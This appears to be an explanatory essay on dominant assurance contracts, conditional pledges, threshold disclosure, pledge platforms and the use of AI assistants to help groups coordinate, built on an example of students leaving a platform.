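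In theory, sponsors also do worse when they don't know what people want. Tabarrok considers 100 people, each of whom values a project at some random amount between 0 and 1. The sponsor does best by requiring about half of them to sign, and the contract then succeeds about half the time. Tabarrok states that the sponsor's profit grows in proportion to the size of the group, but jessicata (2023) disputes this in *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*. Tabarrok's own formula supports jessicata. It multiplies the price people will accept by the number of signers required and by the chance that exactly that number sign, and this chance shrinks as the group grows. With 100 people, the sponsor can expect to make about 2, before paying for the project, out of a total value of about 50. With 10,000 people, the total value is 100 times greater, but the sponsor makes only about 10 times as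 much.

A sponsor can limit the possible loss by offering a fixed sum for signers to share if the contract fails. *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem (Dominant Assurance Contracts)*, an online post, describes a villager who wants his nine neighbours to help him pay for a $90 road. He puts up $20, which those who pledged will share if anyone refuses, so he can't lose more than $20. The students' sponsor could likewise set aside 30 in total instead of promising each signer 1. Even with 59 signers, each would get about 0.5, which is enough to make signing worthwhile. But a lone signer would collect all 30 if the contract failed and only 10 if it succeeded, so she would have a good reason not to recruit her friends.

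The students also don't need a sponsor who makes money from their contract. A rival platform would probably risk 59 for a good chance of 60 new users. (The old platform could equally well pay students to stay.)

Few sponsors have tried refund bonuses outside the laboratory. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024), in *Signaling Quality*, mention a crowdfunding site called EnsureDone, which also used a bonus to raise its own start-up money, and local projects in Próspera, a private city in Honduras. They suggest that sponsors may be short of cash, unwilling to take risks or unfamiliar with the idea, and they concede that, as academics, they may be missing other obstacles.

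### Signing in the hope of failure

Some people may sign only to collect the bonus. The writer Arjun Panickssery offered to review a book on writing style if ten people each sent him $20 by a deadline, and to send each of them $25 back if fewer than ten did. Nine people paid, so each made $5 and Panickssery lost $45. He considered this a near miss, since in theory there is an equilibrium with exactly ten backers.

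Tabarrok's proof allows a less flattering explanation. If the project is worth less to people than its price, the equilibrium has exactly one signer fewer than the threshold, because people sign to collect the bonus but nobody wants to be the one who makes the contract succeed. So if nobody thought the review was worth $20, the theory predicts nine of the ten signers needed, which is what happened. One case can't show which explanation is right, and Panickssery suspected that some of his backers signed for the novelty or were betting on failure.

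A contributor to *Alex Tabarrok advocates for crowdfunding systems with refund*, an online discussion, argues that bonus hunting will seldom be worthwhile. Sincere signers benefit if the contract succeeds, but bonus hunters lose, so a bonus just big enough to attract sincere signers will usually be too small to attract bonus hunters. The students' numbers support this. A student for whom leaving would be 20 worse than staying gains 1 if the contract fails and loses 20 if it succeeds, so she should sign only if she thinks its chance of success is below about 5 per cent. Bonus hunters are therefore a danger mainly to contracts that already look hopeless.

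The same contributor admits some exceptions. A project may be so obviously useless that failure is nearly certain, or one person may sign many times under false names. The students' sponsor could prevent false signatures by checking each name against the class list. A commenter on *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem* adds that people who signed for the bonus might be upset if the contract succeeded, or even try to sabotage it. If 50 sincere students and 10 bonus hunters signed, the contract would succeed, and the 10 would be bound to make a move they never wanted. If those 10 refused to go, the other 50 would lose 5 each.

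### Wrong thresholds and bad projects

The students' threshold is right only because the example says that a platform needs 60 of them. If it needed 70, a contract with a threshold of 60 could send 65 students to a platform that was still too empty, and each would lose 5. If the threshold were 80 and only 65 wanted to leave, the contract would fail although 65 were enough. The students would stay where they were, and the sponsor would owe 65.

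If the threshold is 100, a single refusal stops the move, so nobody can free-ride and signing for the bonus is strictly dominant even in the free-riding version. Tabarrok shows that a sponsor who knows everyone's values would choose this threshold. But it is fragile. If each student independently has a 99 per cent chance of signing, all 100 will sign only about 37 per cent of the time. Tabarrok may have underestimated this fragility. In one of his examples, 100 people value the project at similar amounts and all of them must sign, and he puts the chance of success at over 99 per cent. His numbers imply that each person has a 99.9 per cent chance of signing, which gives the contract only about a 90 per cent chance of success.

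A contract can also succeed when it shouldn't, because whether it takes effect depends only on how many people sign, not on how it affects the others. In the earlier example, where 60 students would gain 600 by leaving and the other 40 would lose 800, the 60 could sign and leave, and a refund bonus would do nothing to protect the 40.

Signers may also misjudge what they are signing up for, and a bonus may help with this. A sponsor who knows a project is bad should think it more likely to fail, and so be less willing to promise a bonus. If so, people can treat the offer of a bonus as a sign of quality, as they do a long warranty.

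*Signaling Quality* tested this with 168 students. Each project needed two investors, who could each put in $1 or take a safe return of $1.50. A good project returned $3 to each investor, and a bad one lost their money. Sponsors knew whether their project was good. If it was bad, an investor had only a one-in-four chance of being warned. If just one of the two invested, a sponsor who had promised a bonus paid that investor $1. In some sessions the sponsors chose whether to promise a bonus, and in others a computer decided at random.

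| | Sponsors chose the bonus | Computer chose at random |
|---|---|---|
| Good projects funded | 45.9% | 17.5% |
| Bad projects funded | 12.7% | 13.5% |

Investors learned from the sponsors' choices, since sponsors offered the bonus for 70 per cent of good projects and only 31 per cent of bad ones. As a result, more good projects found funding, but bad projects succeeded about as often as before. When the sponsor of a bad project offered a bonus, investors funded it 31 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent when the bonus was random. A sponsor who is willing to risk the money can therefore use the bonus to mislead people. Sponsors with good projects left the bonus out 30 per cent of the time, even though they earned $2.39 on average when they offered it and $1.65 when they didn't.

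### What an AI system could add

A sponsor can run any of these contracts without AI, using a web page and a bank account. In the laboratory experiments, the researchers set fixed thresholds and bonuses. An AI system might help by choosing better ones, but the experiments described here did not test this.

The first task would be to estimate how many people will sign. Suppose some of the 100 students like their old platform, the threshold is 60 and the bonus is 1. If each student signs independently with the same probability, a small difference in that probability can greatly change the chance of reaching the threshold.

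| Chance that each student signs | Chance that the contract succeeds | Sponsor's average bill |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 48 |
| 60% | 54% | 26 |
| 70% | 99% | 1 |

A sponsor who asked 20 students at random could easily get an estimate that was off by 10 percentage points, the gap between adjacent rows of the table. An assistant could question all 100 privately, ask follow-up questions, and estimate the likely cost before anyone promised money. Real students would also influence one another, so the results would probably be less predictable than the table implies.

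Better questions won't necessarily produce honest answers. Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) quotes economist Paul Samuelson's 1954 warning that people gain by pretending to want a public good less than they really do. Tabarrok's original paper leaves this problem aside and deals only with getting people to contribute. An assistant that used students' answers to decide how much each should pay would give them a reason to understate their interest. The coordination version is easier because nobody has to pay, and a student who wants to leave gains nothing by hiding it from the assistant.

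The assistant could also adjust the contract's terms. *Signaling Quality* lists the best threshold, bonus size and bonus timing as open questions, and an assistant that ran many contracts could try different combinations and compare the results. An early bonus might, for example, work well in a class where everyone can see the count but be wasted in one where nobody looks until the last day.

An assistant could also learn from failed contracts. Tabarrok points out that after a failed first round, the sponsor knows who signed and who didn't. If 65 students signed a contract with a threshold of 80, the assistant could offer a second one with a threshold of 60. It would have to allow for students who signed the first contract only to collect the refund bonus, since they might not sign one that was likely to succeed.

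Tabarrok left open how the prospect of a second round would affect the first. In the free-riding version, that prospect could do harm, because a student who hopes to be one of the 40 who stay has a reason to refuse the first contract so that the assistant will plan the second without her.

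## Pledges that take effect only if enough people join

A crowdfunding site holds its backers' money until the deadline, then passes it on or gives it back. A student's promise to leave a platform can't be held in the same way. If she signs a contract to leave on Monday, she still has to do it herself, and whoever runs the contract has nothing of hers to keep if she doesn't. Public statements are difficult for another reason, since a student whose name has appeared on a letter can't get her anonymity back the way a backer can get a refund.

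### Promises that nobody can hold in escrow

A conditional pledge is a promise to act, rather than pay, if specified others also act. In the coordination version of the example, students should mostly keep the pledge without enforcement, as long as each believes enough others will go. But that belief is fragile when the number of pledges is close to the threshold.

Suppose 65 students pledge to leave if at least 60 do, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping her word. A student who leaves has a 37 per cent chance of at least 59 others joining her, barely above the one in three she needs to justify leaving. If she thinks each classmate is 89 per cent likely to keep the pledge, her chance drops to 28 per cent, so she should stay, as should everyone who reasons as she does. If 80 students pledge and each is 90 per cent reliable, her chance is above 99.9 per cent.

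An organiser who needs 60 people should therefore collect well over 60 pledges. The spare pledges make the move safe, but in the free-riding version they also make it tempting to break one's word and stay behind.

### Combining people with different conditions

A single threshold works well when everyone needs the same number of people to join before they will take part. If people need different numbers, someone has to work out which of them can join together so that each person's condition is met.

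Ten people might each be willing to act if at least five others do. If nobody has acted yet and each person waits to see five others act first, nobody acts. Another method starts with all ten on a provisional list and removes anyone whose condition the list doesn't meet. Each removal may leave someone else short, so the check is repeated until nobody else drops out. In this case, each person sees nine others on the list, so nobody drops out and all ten act.

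The procedure takes more steps when people set different conditions. Suppose seven of the ten will act only if at least five others do, one needs eight others, and two need ten. The two who need ten drop out first, because there are only nine others. That leaves eight people, so the person who needs eight others has only seven and drops out too. The remaining seven have six others each, which is enough, so they act.

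In *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts* (2026), the MIT researcher Matthew Cashman proves that this procedure finds the largest group whose members all have their conditions met, provided that extra participants never make anyone less willing. If the members of a group would all be willing to join together, each of them sees the rest of that group on the list in the first round, perhaps along with other people, so none of them drops out. The same is true in every later round. The final list therefore contains every such group, and everyone on it has their conditions met, because otherwise somebody would have dropped out. The proof still holds if people's conditions depend on who joins as well as how many, as when a junior employee will sign only if a senior one does.

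The procedure fails if some people's joining deters others. Suppose Eva will go only if Gus goes and Finn doesn't, Finn will go only if Gus goes and Eva doesn't, and Gus will go as long as someone else does. The procedure removes Eva and Finn together, then Gus, and ends with nobody, although Gus could have gone with either Eva or Finn. Those two groups are the same size, so somebody has to choose between them.

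People must also state their conditions honestly. Cashman shows that they have good reason to do so when only the number of participants matters and those left out gain nothing. A person who understates how many others she needs may end up in a group that is too small for her, and one who overstates it may miss a group she would have liked to join. But in the free-riding version, a student who is left out can gain a lot. She may demand more participants than the class has students, hoping that the procedure will drop her and send 60 others. If 41 students do this, the other 59 drop out as well and nobody leaves.

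### Keeping names secret until enough have signed

Cashman's Social Assurance Contract is a form of conditional disclosure for people who stay silent because they expect punishment for speaking. An administrator privately collects signatures on a fixed statement. If the number of signatures reaches a set threshold, the administrator publishes all the names at once. Otherwise, the administrator publishes none and destroys the list. Cashman's example is a letter that asks a firm to change a policy and takes effect only if at least 200 employees sign.

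A smaller case shows what secrecy adds. One employee has already signed an open letter and is content to be the only name on it. Four colleagues agree with the letter, but each will sign only if it has enough names. Counting their own, they need two, three, five and five. The first can sign, which makes two names, and then the second, which makes three. Neither of the remaining two will sign alone, because hers would be only the fourth name. They could agree to sign at the same time, but one might sign and the other back out. An administrator who holds both signatures in secret can publish them together, bringing the total to five. Another colleague who needs six names can then sign openly.

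An anonymous poll would be simpler, and it may be enough if the employer only needs to learn how many people object. But the objectors wouldn't learn who else objects, so they couldn't easily organise anything further.

In Cashman's model, the people who speak out because of the contract are those with the most to lose or the least to gain from speaking. An employer has no need to punish employees who are too frightened to sign anything, so recorded retaliation may rise when a group adopts such a contract, even though people have become freer to speak.

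Reports of misconduct can also be made conditional on other people coming forward. In 2012 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic described information escrows, which store an allegation and release it only under stated conditions, such as a matching allegation from someone else. Callisto, an American non-profit, applies the idea to sexual assault by looking for survivors who have named the same person. The threshold can be as low as two people. But if a single report is enough to start an investigation, each victim may instead wait for someone else to make it.

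### When a contract beats an open letter

The release rule protects people who sign, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will. To examine whether people would sign, Cashman compares the contract with an open letter that everyone signs or declines at the same time (*Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*, 2026).

The comparison starts from a committed first group, which Cashman calls the vanguard, whose members take part whatever the others do. In the paper's numerical example, conditions range from 0 (hostile) to 1 (favourable). The vanguard makes up 10 per cent of the population in the worst conditions and 70 per cent in the best, while all supporters, including the vanguard, make up 20 to 100 per cent. A supporter named on a published list gains 0.4 but loses an amount equal to the share of the population missing from the list, so she benefits only if the list covers more than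 60 per cent of people. Under the contract, the list is published only if it covers at least 60 per cent, and the time and trouble of signing reduce a supporter's payoff by 0.02.

Each supporter has a slightly inaccurate impression of conditions and has to guess what impressions the others have. Cashman shows that when these errors are very small, a borderline supporter should treat every level of turnout among the uncommitted, from none to all, as equally likely.

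Suppose conditions stand at 0.63. The committed group is then about 48 per cent of the population, and all supporters make up about 70 per cent. The average of the possible turnouts is just over 59 per cent, so signing an open letter is slightly worse for a supporter than staying silent. Under the contract, she loses only 0.02 if turnout is below 60 per cent, because her name stays secret, and her gains from higher turnouts outweigh that loss. Only the committed 48 per cent therefore sign the open letter, while all 70 per cent sign the contract.

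Supporters in the example sign the contract when conditions are above 0.618 and the open letter when they are above 0.643. Between these cutoffs, the contract adds more than a fifth of the population to the signatories. Above 0.643 it adds nobody, because everyone would have signed the open letter. Below 0.618 it can do harm, because it keeps all signatures secret, including those of the committed group, which an open letter would have published. The gap between the cutoffs also depends heavily on the burden of signing. If that burden were 0.03 instead of 0.02, the contract would need more favourable conditions than the open letter.

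The advantage disappears in some situations, and the contract then only adds the burden of signing. If the employer can punish 200 people as easily as 20, keeping names secret until the list is long doesn't protect the signers. The contract also doesn't help if the committed group is large enough to reach the threshold alone, or if the names come out even when the contract fails.

The committed group is a demanding requirement. Cashman's prediction that people will sign relies on the committed group being able to reach the threshold alone in the best conditions. Without that, each supporter may expect the contract to fail and not bother to sign, as with an ordinary assurance contract. The groups that most need secrecy may be those in which nobody dares to go first. (A refund bonus might give them a reason to sign, if the sponsor could pay it without exposing anyone.)

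### Leaks and signers who back out

An employer could set up a false contract to collect the names of its critics. An honest administrator could also lose the list to a thief or mention it to a friend. The supporters whom the contract could bring in gain very little by signing, so even a small risk of this kind can outweigh the benefits. By Cashman's formula, supporters between the two cutoffs in the example should sign only if they are more than 98 per cent sure that the contract is genuine.

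Cryptography can reduce the need to trust one person with the list of names. Several trustees can each hold part of a key, so that none of them can read the list alone, while the system can still check whether enough people have signed up. This protects the stored names, but it doesn't protect an employee whose manager sees the sign-up page on her screen.

The alternative is a public call for everyone to speak at a set time. This leaves no list to steal, but each person depends on the others speaking too. The call may be safe enough if the group has many more willing members than it needs and they decide independently whether to follow through. But a threat that frightens half of them that morning could leave the rest exposed.

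Some people may also sign in bad faith and disown the statement as soon as it appears. If signers are protected only by others who stand by the statement, the contract must require more signatures than the number needed for safety. Suppose 60 people must remain for everyone to be safe, 20 of the signers are sure to stay, and up to a fifth of the others may back out. The threshold should then be 70, because losing 10 of the other 50 leaves exactly 60. This calculation depends on a good estimate of how many will back out. It also assumes that every signature belongs to a real, eligible person, and AI-generated fake supporters could make that assumption false.

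### A vote in which people chose when to be named

Braghieri, Bursztyn and Fasnacht (2026), in *Threshold Disclosure in Collective Decisions*, tested a related rule on 298 undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley. The students voted on whether the university should allow transgender women to compete in women's collegiate sports, knowing that the totals would go to the chancellor's office. About 80 per cent of them thought being in favour was more socially acceptable on campus than being against, so voting against was the risky choice.

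The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of three voting rules. Under private voting, other students would never learn how she had voted. Under public voting, they would receive a list of names and votes. Under threshold voting, she chose what share of voters had to agree with her before her vote appeared next to her name, or she could keep it secret regardless.

| | Private | Public | Threshold |
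|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 21.7% | 37.1% | 17.2% |
| Voted against, of all participants | 43.4% | 22.9% | 42.5% |
| Voted in favour, of those who voted | 44.6% | 63.6% | 48.6% |
| Had their vote revealed, of all participants | 0% | 62.9% | 33.3% |

Public voting nearly halved the share of students who voted against and reversed the result. With threshold voting, students voted much as they did in private, and a third of them still had their votes made public. Those who voted against were more cautious. Half of them wanted at least 75 per cent of voters to agree with them before being named, while the median among those in favour was 45 per cent.

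This is good evidence that people will say what they think if they can control when others find out, but weaker evidence that threshold voting matches private voting exactly. The laboratory recruited fewer students than Braghieri and colleagues had planned, and the results are consistent with the share voting against being up to about 15 percentage points higher or lower under threshold voting than under private voting. The experiment also covered only one issue on one campus.

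Threshold voting gave a more honest total than public voting but identified a smaller share of participants as dissenters, so it is less encouraging for anyone who wants dissenters to find one another. Only about 30 per cent of those who voted against under the threshold rule had their votes revealed, or roughly 13 per cent of all participants in that group. Public voting suppressed a great deal of dissent but still put 23 per cent of its participants on record as opponents.

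One reason may be that the threshold counted secret votes as well as published ones. A student who voted against and asked for half the voters to agree with her would have had her vote revealed, because just over half of those who voted in her group were against. But most of the people on her side would have stayed hidden. Cashman's contract counts only the names that will be published. A student who wants the protection of visible allies needs that rule or the elimination procedure described above.

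### What happened to the pledge platforms

People have built websites for conditional pledges for about two decades, but none has been nearly as successful as crowdfunding. Their organisers have struggled to get enough pledges, get people to act on them, and keep the sites running.

The best-documented trial is of Catalyst, a site that Stanford researchers ran from February to May 2013 and described in *Catalyst* (2014). Organisers proposed an event and said how many people it needed, and the site called on those who had signed up only if there were enough of them. Organisers could also set thresholds for separate roles, so that a tutoring session, for example, went ahead only if a tutor and several students had signed up. Of the 30 events that organisers created, 11 (37 per cent) reached their threshold. The paper's success rate is 46 per cent because it leaves out the six events that nobody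 joined.

Events that clearly benefited those who came, such as tutoring and study groups, did best, and flash mobs did worst. One flash mob needed 30 people and got six, although the flash mobs had collected up to 19 "likes" each on Facebook. People were much more willing to approve of an event than to promise to attend. Asking for money as a sign of commitment made them even less willing to promise. A study session that needed 20 students and charged $1 to sign up attracted four.

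Most of those who pledged turned up. Almost all the students who signed up for tutoring came, as did more than 90 per cent of the food bank's volunteers. But the food bank figure is weak evidence about conditional pledges, since its events either needed only one volunteer or set a maximum but no minimum. A game of human chess, in which people stood in for the pieces, was a harder test. It needed 18 people and 23 signed up, but only 16 came, and the game went ahead because a few onlookers joined in. Spare pledges should cover such a shortfall, but five were too few here.

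Weekly events tended to start well and then lose people. A weekly tea kept going with the help of a low threshold and regular e-mail reminders, while attendance fell at events with few or no reminders. The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show that the thresholds caused any of the successes.

The larger sites ran into similar problems. PledgeBank, a British site, let people promise to do something if a stated number of others would too. One of its makers wrote in the blog post *Part 2* (2012) that the site hadn't had the impact it should have. He thought it had tried to cover too many kinds of pledge, and he agreed with readers who said that getting people to do things was always going to be a struggle.

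A few years later, some friends founded CollAction. It began with small campaigns, such as a meat-free month and switching to a fairer bank, with targets of 50 and 100 people. It then focused on larger ones, including a summer of buying fewer new clothes. In *CollAction history and lessons learned*, one of the founders reports that around 30,000 people had made commitments through the site, but this figure doesn't show how many kept them. The volunteers who ran the site struggled to find funding. They eventually put most of their effort into the clothing campaign and looked for a new team to take over the site.

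### Spartacus.app, 2024 to 2026

Spartacus.app hid the names of people who made conditional pledges until a campaign reached its threshold. Until then, members of the group could see only how many people had pledged. The project received a $34,000 grant in February 2024 and released a first version that June. According to its funding proposal, opponents might set traps or use fake accounts, so the project planned identity checks and invitation codes to stop them, but the site could not force anyone to keep a promise. A commenter on the proposal suspected that the lack of a good tool was a smaller obstacle than the difficulty of getting people to do anything at all, and the founder, Jordan Braunstein, agreed.

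In spring 2026, Braunstein explained why the pilots had stalled. He had spent late 2024 and much of 2025 approaching trade unions, political groups and charities, and found that they needed a great deal of trust before they would try an unproven site. They also had tight budgets, committees to satisfy and compliance rules to meet. Small trials with informal groups rarely reached their thresholds. The most valuable uses were the hardest to serve, because the chance to act was often brief and outsiders couldn't see what a particular group needed. His first engineer left in early 2025, and the next disappeared without warning in January 2026, halfway through a promising trial.

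Some of this was itself a coordination problem. Braunstein says he heard through most of 2025 that no organisation wanted to be the first to work with an obscure start-up. In 2026 he narrowed the project's main focus to AI safety, where he already knew people, and within two weeks nine organisations had signed non-binding letters saying they would try the site if it found funding. The project had money for only another eight to ten weeks.

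This is one founder's explanation, written while he was looking for donors, and he had reasons to blame circumstances instead of a lack of demand. But his complaints about trust and timing are specific, and they fit Cashman's model, in which small doubts and costs are enough to keep people from signing.

### Which of these failures AI might fix

These platforms were websites that people ran by hand, so what follows about AI is conjecture based on what went wrong.

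Assistants look most promising for finding the right moment to start a pledge. Braunstein wanted groups to come to him when the time was right, but few had heard of his site. An assistant that already helps a group's members with their messages might detect that 40 of them have complained about the same policy this week and that the decision is due on Friday. But it would then hold a list of critics that an employer might want, so employees would be wise not to tell it anything if their employer provides it.

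An assistant could also ask each of the 100 students who else would have to join before she did, run the elimination procedure, and tell the organiser whether a different date or a milder statement would bring in more people. Many people would probably need help to state their condition accurately. In the Berkeley experiment, about a fifth of the students in the threshold group got at least one question about the rule wrong on their first attempt, even after watching a video about it. An assistant could explain the rule again and work through examples with them. It could also estimate no-shows from past events and raise the threshold to allow for them. The researchers behind Catalyst suggested adding such a prediction.

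Reminders clearly help, but an ordinary e-mail program can send them. AI would improve on this only if it could tell who was wavering and why. AI might also write and repair more of the software, which could ease the shortage of engineers that twice nearly halted Spartacus.app.

AI seems less likely to help make people trust the site. A union committee that won't give its members' names to an unknown start-up has no obvious reason to give them to the start-up's AI system. An AI administrator could leak the list or break the release rule just as a person could, and most signers couldn't inspect it. Independent trustees and a divided key address that worry more directly.

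Checking that people acted is also difficult. An assistant with the right access could confirm that a student had closed her account, because that leaves a digital trace. It couldn't easily confirm that someone had stopped eating meat or refused to work late. Checking matters most in the prisoner's dilemma version, where a student has a strong incentive to pledge and then keep her account if nobody can tell.

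## When many people follow the same assistant's advice

Unlike a contract or a pledge, advice doesn't commit anyone to anything, but it can still move a group if enough people receive it. Suppose 70 of the 100 students use the same AI assistant, and it tells all 70 to leave the platform on 1 March. They can ignore the message, but each of them now has some reason to think that many others will leave that day. In the coordination version of the example, a student who believes this strongly enough has sufficient reason to leave too.

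### Why a mere suggestion can work

Schelling pointed out in 1960 that people can often coordinate without talking by choosing an option that stands out to everyone, which theorists call a focal point. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Eiffel Tower as a place to meet in Paris. 1 March is no better a day to leave than 2 March, but once the assistant has named it, the students expect one another to leave that day.

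The game theorist Robert Aumann described a more general way for advice to work. An outside adviser recommends a move to each player, perhaps after drawing lots. The recommendations form a correlated equilibrium if nobody gains by disobeying her recommendation when everyone else obeys theirs. In the coordination version, "Everyone leaves on 1 March" meets this condition whether all 100 students receive the advice or only the 70 do.

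An adviser can also arrange outcomes that people would struggle to reach alone. Suppose two friends want to join the same new platform but prefer different ones. Each gets 9 if both join her own favourite, 3 if both join the other's, and 0 if they split up. In the equilibrium where they choose independently and at random, they often split up and average 2.25 each. *Coordination via correlation* gives this figure for a game of this kind. An assistant would raise the average to 6 by tossing a coin and telling both friends the result.

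In the free-riding version, the assistant could draw 60 of its 70 users by lot, privately tell them to leave, and tell the other 10 to stay. Exactly 60 leaving is an equilibrium, so nobody gains by disobeying. The lottery also decides who leaves, which an assurance contract does not. But the plan needs all 60 to leave, so a student should leave only if she thinks each of the other 59 is more than 98 per cent likely to obey. The 30 students who don't use the assistant get 12 without entering the lottery, which gives users a good reason to delete it before the draw. In the prisoner's dilemma version the plan fails, because each student is always better off staying.

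### How many users have to comply

In the coordination version, suppose the 30 non-users stay and each user follows the advice with probability q, independently. A user who leaves needs at least 59 of the other 69 users to leave too. The chance of this is the sum of C(69, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(69 − k) over every k from 59 to 69, where C(69, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 69. Leaving is worthwhile if this chance is above 1/3, which requires q to be above about 0.83.

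Small changes in q have a large effect around that point. If each of the others is 80 per cent likely to comply, the exodus has a 16 per cent chance of succeeding, and a student who joins it loses 2.6 on average. At 90 per cent, the chance of success rises to 92 per cent, and she gains 8.8 on average.

The required compliance also depends on the assistant's market share.

| Students who use the assistant | Others who must follow | Compliance needed |
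|---|---|---|
| 59 or fewer | More than there are | Impossible |
| 60 | 59 of 59 | 98% |
| 65 | 59 of 64 | 90% |
| 70 | 59 of 69 | 83% |
| 80 | 59 of 79 | 72% |
| 100 | 59 of 99 | 57% |

If five of the 30 non-users were also certain to leave, the 70 users would need to be only about 75 per cent reliable.

A student may be unable to estimate how likely her classmates are to follow the advice. If she treats every number of followers from 0 to 69 as equally likely, the chance that at least 59 follow is 11 in 70, or about 16 per cent, so she should stay. A student this uncertain should go only if the assistant has at least 89 users.

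These calculations assume she knows that the other users received the same advice. Chatbots usually answer people in private, so she might think the assistant was responding only to her own complaints about the platform. Suppose each of the others would comply with 90 per cent probability if the message went to everyone, and would otherwise stay. She should then leave only if she thinks there is at least a 36 per cent chance that everyone got the message. Even this is too optimistic, because her classmates have the same doubt about her. If that doubt lowers their compliance to 80 per cent, she should stay even if she is certain that everyone got the message. To move the group, an assistant would have to tell its users openly that it had sent all 70 the same message.

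### Whether people follow shared advice

Experiments suggest that people often follow advice given to their whole group, though this depends heavily on the group and on how the advice reaches them. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2011), in *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game*, put students in New Zealand into groups of five. Each student chose a number from 1.1 to 1.7. Everyone's earnings rose with the lowest number in the group, but each student paid more for choosing a higher one. All five earned the most if they all chose 1.7, but if one chose a low number, those who chose higher paid extra for nothing.

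After five rounds, the experimenters advised everyone to choose 1.7. In groups that stayed together, all five members had chosen it in 1 per cent of the earlier plays. This rose to 56 per cent when each student received the advice on paper and knew that the others had the same sheet, and to 88 per cent when somebody also read it aloud. But when the experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round, neither form of the advice was enough. Members of those groups each needed a 50-cent bonus, on top of the usual 85 cents, for every round in which all five chose 1.7.

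The students leaving their platform resemble both kinds of group. They know one another, but they would move only once, so they wouldn't have ten rounds to win back a doubter. Their task is easier in one respect, because the move still works if up to 10 of the 70 users stay.

Reading advice aloud may matter less when the game is simpler. *Common and almost common knowledge of credible assignments in a coordination game* reports that in a stag hunt with two equilibria, most people reached the better one only when they received a recommendation, whether or not that recommendation was fully common knowledge.

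People seem to hesitate mainly because they don't trust one another to follow the advice. *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria* reports that participants in an experiment were reluctant to follow some of the private recommendations they received. They followed them when playing against robots that always obeyed, even if another person collected the robot's earnings. This suggests they had been held back by doubt that the other player would follow, rather than by concern about what that player would earn. People also judge the advice itself. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, found that players typically followed recommendations only when these formed a correlated equilibrium that paid better than the equilibria available without advice.

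In these experiments the adviser was a person or a printed message. Machines have also helped groups of people coordinate by taking part as players. In 2017 Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis found that simple bots whose moves were slightly random improved coordination in networks of people, even though the bots gave no advice. Newer work, such as *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), still cites this result.

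Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues (2025) ran a closer test in *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets*. They had 129 people play 25 rounds as firms in three-firm markets, choosing how much to produce. A simple formula recommended quantities, which the researchers compared to the output of a chatbot. In some groups, they secretly lowered the recommendations towards the quantity that would maximise the three firms' joint profit at their customers' expense. By the last round, people in these groups were producing about 6 units less than people without advice. The competitive equilibrium was about 25 units. The people in these groups made no agreement, and they trusted the formula about as much as people who received unbiased advice.

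Participants followed individual advice more consistently than advice they knew the whole group had received. This may be less of a problem for an assistant that sends 70 students the same date, because a student does best by leaving when the others leave. A firm in this market does best by producing more when its rivals produce less, so participants had little reason to match one another.

Users may also not follow an assistant's advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes incentivised behaviour* (2026), 572 people decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. They preferred the AI's advice to human advice, but neither changed how much they gave. But whether one person's donation was worthwhile didn't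 depend on what others gave, so the advice couldn't work by changing what people expected of each other. None of these experiments tested a real AI assistant advising dozens of people who needed to change their behaviour together.

### What language models do among themselves

More experiments have tested whether language models can coordinate with one another. We can learn little from them about whether people will follow advice, but they matter if each student asks her own assistant and the assistants have to arrive at the same answer.

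Ballestero and colleagues gave 301 people and 16 models twelve open questions, such as naming a city or a colour. They rewarded some people for matching a random partner and others for differing, and gave the models corresponding instructions. The table shows how often two people, or two copies of the same model, gave the same answer.

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| No reason to match or differ | 14% | 58% |
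| Matching pays | 31% | 72% |
| Differing pays | 4% | 27% |

The models agreed so often partly because they were already alike, but they also chose focal points when they had to match each other. They chose 1 only about 6 per cent of the time when asked for any positive number, but 79 per cent of the time when they had to match. So separate copies of one assistant might well send students to the same rival platform without communicating. They would be worse at the free-riding version, where some students must leave and others stay, unless one system drew lots for everyone.

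Different models can coordinate if they can talk. In a small pilot reported in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), four different models played a stag hunt. Cooperation rose from zero to 96.7 per cent when each could send a one-word message. With two pairs of models from the same families, it rose from 52.2 to 100 per cent. Messages were less useful when models could gain by free-riding. In a game where models contributed to a common fund and could punish one another, messages raised contributions from 48 to 71 per cent but cut average earnings from 184 to 128, because other models exploited and punished those that announced good intentions.

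In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) found a similar divide among 41 models. In a game much like the New Zealand one, 64 per cent of the models' play was close to the best outcome for the group, compared with only 2.4 per cent in a game with a strong temptation to free-ride.

Models have done less well when they had to adjust to one another over time. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared groups of 2 to 17 models with data on human groups from 2011. Each player picked a number, and the group had to hit a hidden total knowing only how far off its sum was. People tended to correct too little and changed their numbers less as they got closer, while models tended to correct too much and kept changing theirs,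 so the sum often swung back and forth around the target. In the largest human groups, 19 per cent of players helped by choosing a number and never changing it, which no model did. The models included DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now well behind the best, so the gap may have narrowed.

### When some students use a different assistant

Suppose the other 30 students use a rival assistant. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) models competing advisers that each try to do the best for their own clients. In its example of a coordination game, where the majority shares a prize, clients of the adviser with 90 per cent of the market do better than those of the adviser with 10 per cent. In a prisoner's dilemma the small adviser's clients do better, losing 0.4 on average while the large adviser's clients lose 2.3. The large adviser tells its clients to cooperate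 because they mostly meet one another, and the small adviser tells its clients to exploit that cooperation.

The model assumes that clients always obey, but they might not in the prisoner's dilemma version. In the coordination version, a student's best choice is the assistant that most of her classmates use. If her classmates reason the same way, one assistant may end up advising nearly everyone.

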